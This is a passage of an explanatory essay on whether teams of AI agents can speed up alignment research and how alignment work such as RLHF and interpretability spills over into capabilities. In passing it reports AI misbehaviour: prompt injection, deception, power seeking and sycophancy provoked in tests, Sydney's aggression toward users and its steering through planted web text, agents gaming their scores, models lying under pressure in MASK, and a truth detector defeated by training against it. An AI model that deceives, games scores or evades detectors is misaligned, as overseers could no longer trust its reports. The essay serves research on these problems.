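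Higher scores also seemed to bring smaller and smaller gains in safety. For two of the failures, Chen and colleagues took a few methods from different points in the rankings and had another AI system try to provoke the bad behaviour in long conversations, then rate the worst of it from 1 to 10. For prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing, the untrained model was rated 8.7, a middling method 2.5 and the winner 2.1. For deception, the winner did no better than a middling method. If this holds more widely, doubling a team might raise its score without making the model much safer.

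### Whether agents need different directions

Assigning agents different directions helped in the April study, but giving each agent a different human idea did not help in the August study. The August test compared teams on jailbreaks. Some teams had no human idea, some had one idea shared by all five agents, and some had a different idea for each agent. The teams with no human idea finished slightly ahead, though by less than the margin of error.

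| | April | August |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Learning from a weaker model | Resisting jailbreaks |
| Guidance for each agent | A different broad direction | A different detailed human idea |
| Teams of each kind | 1 | 7 |
| Variety of ideas | Lasted | Gone within about 20 methods |
| Effect on the score | Faster gains, higher finish | None detected |

Chen and colleagues also found that variety stayed roughly flat or fell slightly during the ten main runs while scores kept improving. This is weak evidence that variety doesn't matter, because they tracked the best score so far, which can never fall.

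Neither study was designed to explain the disagreement, so any explanation is a guess. The most plausible one is that the August agents did not stay different long enough. They were free to drop their starting ideas, and they could all see a ranking of one another's methods. By the second half of the run, all three kinds of team had settled on nearly the same approach. If this explanation is right, the August result shows that different starting points don't guarantee lasting variety, but not whether lasting variety would help.

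The problems may also differ. If researchers have already published a good way to resist jailbreaks, agents that read the literature first lose little by all adopting it, while learning from a weaker model may have had more approaches left to try. The August agents ran on a newer model, which may be better at choosing directions. Finally, the April result may have been luck.

Two other experiments bear on the first explanation. Chen and colleagues let agents test only ideas that an AI judge found surprising, throughout the run. Scores were as good as before or better, but in the long conversations the new methods were much safer for power seeking and less safe for sycophancy. *AReaL-RSI* (2026) gave agents lasting specialised roles and had them share what they learned, mostly while making programs for graphics chips run faster. This beat both working independently and sharing without the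 roles in all seven comparisons. That fits the idea that agents have to stay different, although the problems had nothing to do with alignment.

### Research without a score

Much alignment research has no score to improve. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked people who had written those papers to review the results. One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model for tabular data receives data unlike what it has processed before.

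Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model usage, and extra money for experiments. The agents did all the engineering themselves, including running hundreds of experiments. But the reviewers gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents began with reasonable ideas, similar to those the human authors had started with, but abandoned them after small, weak tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, the agents added caveats instead of trying something new. They could have begun again with fresh helper agents that knew nothing of the failed approaches, but they rarely did.

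Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that several more weeks would not have helped, although more reasoning at each step improved the papers. When they repeated one test with GPT-5.6 Sol, it spent the whole budget in just over two days and made most of the same mistakes.

The study is small, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. The human authors had also spent months on their own papers. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that runaway AI progress is imminent. Still, the faults in the AI's papers were basic enough that these biases probably didn't decide the outcome.

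The study doesn't show what would happen with a hundred separate attempts at each question. One might succeed, but somebody would have to recognise that it had. The agents' own AI reviewer was right not to accept any of the drafts, but it never saw a good paper, so nobody knows whether it would have accepted one.

Adding agents may also fail to correct mistakes they all make. Copies of one model share the same weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so they tend to share its biases. Trammell remarks that a hundred copies of Einstein might have made slower progress on quantum mechanics than Einstein and the physicist Niels Bohr together. In the August study, 98% of the methods for sycophancy used the same basic technique.

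Statistics gives a rough idea of how much this could matter. If every pair of judgements has a correlation of ρ (rho), then averaging n of them is only as good as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. If ρ were 0.5, nine agents would be worth 1.8 independent judges, and a million would be worth just under 2. On a gradable problem, the score can expose a shared mistake. On the fuzzy tasks that worry Bowkis and colleagues, a million agents could agree on a wrong answer and nothing would contradict them.

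### People and institutions

*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper at the 2026 ICML conference, argues that progress in alignment research depends on building institutional capacity, and that the main obstacles are structural. It challenges the assumption that alignment research will become more productive as AI becomes more capable. Some forecasters who hold this view expect most alignment work to happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months.

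The Anthropic studies give this some support. People had to choose the problems, build the tests and close the loopholes. In the August study, they read about 25 of each test's questions and 25 of a model's answers before accepting the test. Wen and colleagues expect the bottleneck to move from having ideas to designing good tests.

Suppose people need four weeks to build a test, and five agents then need two days to find a good method. Doubling the agents to ten might cut the total from 30 days to 29. However, people can reuse the same test for many later runs, and three researchers covered ten failures, though with a large company's models and computers. Institutions may limit how many problems agents can start on more than how fast agents solve each one.

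### Trammell's experiment and the first results

The experiment Trammell proposed in July 2026 would measure the returns directly by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem and the same amount of time. At some size, extra agents would mostly repeat one another's work or be too hard to coordinate. The experimenters could then test whether better coordination tools raised that limit.

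His example is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible on eight chips. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, considers such contests useful because their history shows roughly how much human effort each advance took. By April 2026, AI agents had produced four recent improvements. METR later estimated very roughly that each further 1% improvement costs $2,500 in human labour.

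The closest test so far is in *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), which compared four agents with a single agent on four tasks. The four agents did better on three tasks, including a 21% gain on an optimisation puzzle. They did no better on the task most like Trammell's example, training a small language model. If score is counted as progress, a 21% gain from four times as many agents would give a λ of about 0.14. But scores often get harder to raise near the top, so λ could be much higher if progress were measured by speed.

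Those four agents also slowed down, gaining only 1.2% on the puzzle in the second half of the run. Letting agents talk to one another didn't prevent this. Periodically clearing their memories helped on at least one task, where a team that did so finished 15% ahead of agents working in parallel. Agents that remember their past attempts may keep returning to them, and adding more agents doesn't solve that.

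Earlier experiments gave mixed results. *AutoScientists* (2026) tested teams of different sizes on scientific tasks, and the largest team was never the best. On one task, the two smallest teams beat the standard team of nine. In *ENPIRE* (2026), adding agents greatly shortened the time needed to teach robots a skill, but each new agent came with its own robot, so the test shows the benefit of adding researchers and equipment together. *AIRA_2* (2026) ran one, two, four and eight agents for 72 hours and fitted a formula to their scores. The formula assumes diminishing returns, so its fit isn't evidence for them.

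The benefit of extra agents seems to depend on the type of work, as people who distinguish serial from parallel work would expect. Google Research's *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* reports large gains on tasks that divide easily, but small gains or even losses on tasks whose steps must follow in order. The title of a related paper by Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, suggests another limit, since a strong enough model may do as well alone.

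Coordinating AI agents may take little computation. In *Stateless Language Agents* (2026), the agent directing the others accounted for less than 1% of the text the whole system processed, compared with 8–11% in a rival system. This fits Trammell's expectation that AI researchers will be easier to coordinate than people. But none of these experiments involved anywhere near the thousands or millions of agents he has in mind, and none was about alignment.

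The April study's problem would be a good place to start, since Wen and colleagues released their code. Experimenters could run teams of 1, 3, 9, 27 and 81 agents, measure how long each takes to reach a set score, and confirm the winning methods on data that no agent had seen. Tripling the team would cut the time to a third if λ = 1 and to 58% if λ = 0.5. At the April study's prices and hours per agent, one run of each size would cost at most about $240,000. Seven runs of each, as in the August test of human ideas, would cost about $1.7 million.

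## How much alignment research has raised AI capabilities

Estimates of how much alignment research has raised AI capabilities depend on guesses about what other people would have done without it, since nobody can observe how much later today's AI systems would have arrived. The best-known example of a capability spillover is the training method that helped turn language models into usable chat assistants.

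### Learning from human feedback

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers and choose the ones they prefer. A second model, called the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the first model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. This lets them train for qualities that people can recognise but can't easily define, such as helpfulness.

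Without further training, a language model mainly continues text, so it may respond to a question with more questions. RLHF and simpler methods taught models to answer instead. OpenAI used RLHF for ChatGPT, which had an estimated 100 million monthly users two months after its launch in November 2022.

Much of the early work on RLHF came from people worried about AI safety. Paul Christiano, who worked on it at OpenAI, recounts its history in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He wanted to get a basic method working so that researchers could move on to harder problems, such as supervising much more capable systems. Proposals such as debate also depend on learning from slow, expensive human judgement, and most researchers he talked to before 2017 considered such learning impractical. The first project succeeded in 2017. Geoffrey Irving then joined OpenAI, hoping to start with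 RLHF and go on to debate, and built a larger team that applied RLHF to language models.

Christiano guesses that his work on RLHF and early language models sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent while he was doing it, and brought powerful AI closer by a few days. His estimate is this low mainly because he thinks others would have developed RLHF once it became commercially important. His team did it before then, so alignment researchers got a head start while companies gained little. He also thinks training a model on examples of good conversations would have worked nearly as well.

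One commenter objected that if RLHF would have happened anyway, Christiano's work on it made no difference. Christiano replied that doing things sooner matters. That seems right, but doing them sooner brings forward the harms as well as the benefits, so his defence works only if the head start helped alignment researchers more than it helped companies. He concedes that he had expected debate and similar methods to start working on fairly small models, but they needed models about a hundred times larger. Researchers could therefore have waited for somebody else to develop RLHF and worked on other things in the meantime.

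The strongest reply came from Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong. He estimated that ChatGPT brought about $10 billion of extra investment into AI, partly by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft, and he credited RLHF with at least half of this. He also doubted that others would have developed RLHF soon. Apart from Anthropic, which employed many of the same people, no other leading company had set up its own RLHF training by then.

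Habryka and Christiano disagreed less than it first seemed. Habryka guessed that total AI investment in 2023 would be $200–500 billion, so an extra $10 billion would be 2–5% of it. Christiano accepted that this was possible. He thought ChatGPT's release had brought human-level AI closer by 1 to 4 weeks. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because he expected much of the new money to go directly into building such systems.

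If RLHF accounts for half of Habryka's figure, it shortened the time available for alignment research by four to eight weeks. Eight weeks is about 3% of a five-year period. Even on this pessimistic estimate, RLHF would have compensated for the lost time if it made alignment researchers a little over 3% more productive for the rest of those five years, unless the decisive work has to be done in sequence.

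Two comparisons might help show how much RLHF itself contributed to ChatGPT, but neither isolates its effect. The first is between two models from 2022. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate the answers that people had rated most highly, and trained text-davinci-003 using a reward model and reinforcement learning. Christiano considered text-davinci-003 a modest improvement. Other commenters pointed out that the two models may have learned from different data. Text-davinci-002's training also relied on human ratings, so under a broad definition of RLHF, both models used it.

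The second comparison involves Microsoft's Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, which behaved aggressively towards some users in early 2023. Habryka believed Microsoft had trained it with the best available alternative to RLHF, and called the result "economically unviable". Others thought Microsoft had done a poor job, because Sydney repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF did not. Sydney could also search the web, and some users tried to steer it by planting text for it to find.

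RLHF is good evidence that alignment research can cancel part of its own benefit, though estimates of this effect range from days to months. OpenAI could reduce one source of doubt by training the same model with and without RLHF and letting users choose between the two versions, but this wouldn't show how long other companies would have taken to develop RLHF.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) may not be the largest contribution to AI capabilities from people concerned about safety. Christiano thinks the stronger criticism is that such people helped train large language models at all. He also expects that if they had avoided RLHF, companies would have caught up through faster progress later, undoing most of the delay. One reader replied that it would be better if people then decided not to rush.

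### Interpretability and open publication

Interpretability researchers face a similar problem when they decide whether to publish. The clearest example of a spillover into capabilities is probably H3, a language model design from 2022. Most language models are *transformers*, which use a mechanism called attention to look back at earlier text. "Hungry Hungry Hippos", the paper that introduced H3, looked for an alternative to attention that needs less computation, so it tested existing alternatives on two small memory tasks.

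One of these tasks came from interpretability. Researchers at Anthropic had found circuits called *induction heads*, which find an earlier occurrence of a pattern and copy what followed it. The existing alternatives to attention did badly on both tasks, and the designers built H3 to do better. A small model that combined H3 with two layers of attention predicted text slightly better than an ordinary transformer of the same size.

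It is hard to say how much the interpretability finding contributed. The second task tests much the same ability, and machine-learning researchers had used versions of it since at least 2014, so the designers might have found the same weakness without knowing about induction heads.

Few other interpretability findings have led to concrete performance improvements, as one of the reviews discussed earlier complained, so the field has probably done little to raise AI capabilities. Some findings have improved safety instead. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) partly succeeded in making models more honest with representation engineering, which directly changes the activity inside a model.

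Publishing alignment research lets outsiders check its claims, which matters in a field with no accepted measure of whether an explanation is right. Researchers at universities and nonprofits also depend on published work, and companies can't adopt safety methods they don't know about. Soares and others who worry about lost time reply that capabilities researchers read the same papers.

Publishing the tools could also make them less reliable. A commenter on Christiano's post imagined a truth detector that reads a model's internal activity. A developer trains one model until the detector reports that it is honest, then trains a second model to give the same answers without training it against the detector. The commenter expected the first model to score as more honest on the detector, though the two behave identically. If developers train models against a published detector, it may stop working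 as an independent check.

Researchers could publish ways of detecting bad behaviour and hold back findings that suggest how to build better models, but it would be hard to tell in advance which findings those are. Induction heads, for example, were a discovery about how models use earlier text, and nobody could easily have predicted that they would help somebody design a rival to the transformer.

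### Safety scores that rise with capability

A more capable model may score better on safety tests even if nobody has done any safety research. If people count this improvement as alignment progress, the field looks more productive than it is. Researchers may also spend years on problems that larger models would have solved anyway.

*Safetywashing* tried to find out how common this is. Its team collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and put them on a common scale. They then gave each model a capability score, which was a weighted average of its 12 test scores, with the weights chosen to separate the models as much as possible (the *first principal component*). This single number captured about 71% of the variation in the test scores, because models that did well on one test usually did well on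 the others.

They then ranked the same models on each safety benchmark and compared the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. For comparison, math scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of 81.5%. In every row below, a higher score means a safer model.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
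|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages, used in research on oversight | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding social stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing disguised harmful requests | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding ruthless behaviour in text games | −49.9% |
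| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

About half of the benchmarks were closely tied to capability. Scores on tests of what a model knows tended to rise with capability, while scores on tests of how it behaves often didn't. The team warns against relying on this pattern without measuring how closely each new benchmark tracks capability.

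Whether calibration appears to improve with capabilities can depend on the formula used to measure it. A model is well *calibrated* if, for example, the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. The Brier score, a common measure, averages the squared difference between the model's confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. Suppose one model is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time, and another is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.09. The second model scores better only because it is more accurate. In the study, Brier scores had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure that leaves out this effect.

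These correlations show how easily people can mistake capability gains for alignment progress, but not that alignment research made AI more capable. They also compare different models, so a method could still make a given model safer on a benchmark where more capable models score higher. The team replies that a popular benchmark creates strong pressure to raise the score in the easiest way, which is usually to build a more capable model.

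Later studies mostly agree that capability doesn't reliably bring safe behaviour. The MASK benchmark separates lying from ignorance by asking a model the same thing twice, once neutrally and once under pressure to say something false. A model counts as lying if its answer under pressure contradicts its neutral one. Using this benchmark, Ren and colleagues found that models trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 87.3%) but less honest (−59.9%). Their paper shares several authors with the earlier paper, so it isn't an independent check.

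*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) provides more independent evidence. It compares about 20 models' scores on two knowledge tests with their results on other tests. Models with more knowledge tended to do better at customer-service tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44). Knowledge had little correlation with resisting jailbreaks (0.08). With roughly twice as many models, the two safety correlations became −0.16 and 0.34, although the changes were within the margin of error. In an earlier comparison, an apparent trade-off between two safety benchmarks among seven models disappeared when the sample grew to 18.

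*Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) tested only eight AI agents that operate phones, so its results are tentative. The agents' general skill correlated at 0.91 with how often they took any relevant action at a dangerous moment, but at only 0.24 with how often they chose the safe action when they did act. Two agents with nearly the same general score, about 53%, chose safely 88% and 31% of the time.

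Alignment may have its own general factor. Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, tested 24 models on 904 scenarios and found that models which did well on one kind of alignment usually did well on the others. Capability could explain some of this pattern, since several of the most advanced models scored highest. But Mistral's largest model scored lower than its smallest, so capability probably doesn't explain all of it. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) finds that there is also still a general capability factor among leading models, which accounts for 79.4% of the variation in their benchmark scores.

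Alignment researchers have something to add if safe behaviour doesn't come automatically. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in AI agents, reports that safety-specific training reduced the agents' vulnerabilities much more than general improvements would predict. But a benchmark can be independent of capability and still measure safety poorly. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% test only for known risks.

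### Tools that automate research

An AI agent that can run alignment experiments can usually run capabilities experiments too, because both involve writing code, training models and analysing the results. Developers' plans don't separate the two kinds of research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind as expecting automated AI researchers within a few years, with no suggestion that these would work only on safety. AI already generates half of Google's new code.

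The same tools may help capabilities researchers more than alignment researchers. Chan and colleagues think safety research could be harder to speed up because safety is harder to measure, especially if AI systems hide their misbehaviour. Suppose AI agents make easily graded work ten times as fast but don't speed up the rest. If 90% of capabilities work and half of alignment work is easily graded, capabilities research becomes about 5.3 times as fast overall and alignment research about 1.8 times. Dangerous AI would then arrive so much sooner that alignment researchers would finish only about a third as much work before it arrived as they would have without the agents.

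These percentages are invented, and nobody has published the data needed to replace them. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear whether AI raises safety teams' productivity more or less than other teams'. They suggest that companies survey both groups regularly. A better but more expensive method would randomly assign safety and capabilities tasks to people with and without AI help, then compare the gains. Most existing tests of AI researchers cover software engineering, so this method would first require more tests for work such as interpretability.

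Even if automating research helps capabilities more than alignment, alignment researchers may not be responsible for much of the difference, because AI companies have strong commercial reasons to automate research and would do so without them. They would be responsible for more of it if they solved a problem that was holding everyone back, such as how to stop agents from gaming their scores, and published the solution.

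Small improvements could also build on one another. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to runaway growth within six years. The paper is about economic growth rather than alignment, but if areas of research are linked in this way, a research tool built for one purpose would soon speed up work on others.

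### How large the offset could be

Most people working on AI don't work on safety, though the share depends on who is counted. The figures below come from the counts discussed earlier.

| What is counted | Safety | Comparison | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff of four leading AI companies, March 2026 | 373 | More than 11,000 employees | About 3% |
| Researchers across the field | About 600 | Perhaps 30,000 working on capabilities | About 2% |
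| Papers at two leading conferences, 2026 | 999 | 11,979 accepted papers | 8.3% |

The first row may understate safety's share of research staff, because the 11,000 employees include people who do no research. Safety's share of spending is even smaller. Coefficient Giving's $351 million for safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2025 is less than 0.2% of the lower end of Habryka's guess for AI investment in 2023, though companies also pay for safety research.

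Christiano uses the small share as an argument that spillovers are small too. Safety researchers are few and aren't trying to speed up AI, and he thinks extra people add less and less to capabilities research anyway. This is a reasonable starting point, but a few unusually useful results could outweigh it. If safety researchers are a fraction s of the workforce, and each contributes r times as much to capabilities as the average person outside safety, then

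safety's share of capabilities progress = sr / (sr + 1 − s)

The table uses s = 3.4%, from the first row above. Its last two columns show how alignment progress changes before dangerous AI arrives if the number of safety researchers and their spillovers both double.

| Capabilities contribution per safety researcher (r) | Share of capabilities progress | Effect of doubling, λ = 1 | Effect of doubling, λ = 0.5 |
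|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4% | +99% | +41% |
| 1 | 3.4% | +93% | +37% |
| 10 | 26% | +59% | +12% |

For spillovers to cancel the whole benefit of doubling the field, r would have to be about 20 if λ = 0.5, or about 7 if λ = 0.25.

If one of 373 safety researchers made a discovery worth as much as a year's work by 373 average colleagues, it would bring r to 1 for that year. RLHF may have been at least this valuable, so a survey of typical projects could miss most of the spillover.

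Estimating r would require listing major advances in capabilities and tracing each one back to the work it relied on. Starting from well-known safety projects instead would overstate the problem, because people remember the ones that spilled over. For each advance that depended on safety research, it would be most useful to estimate how much later someone else would have made it. Company records could help with this. For example, if they showed that Google's engineers were already planning their own version of RLHF in 2021, Christiano's estimate of a few days would look much more plausible than Habryka's.
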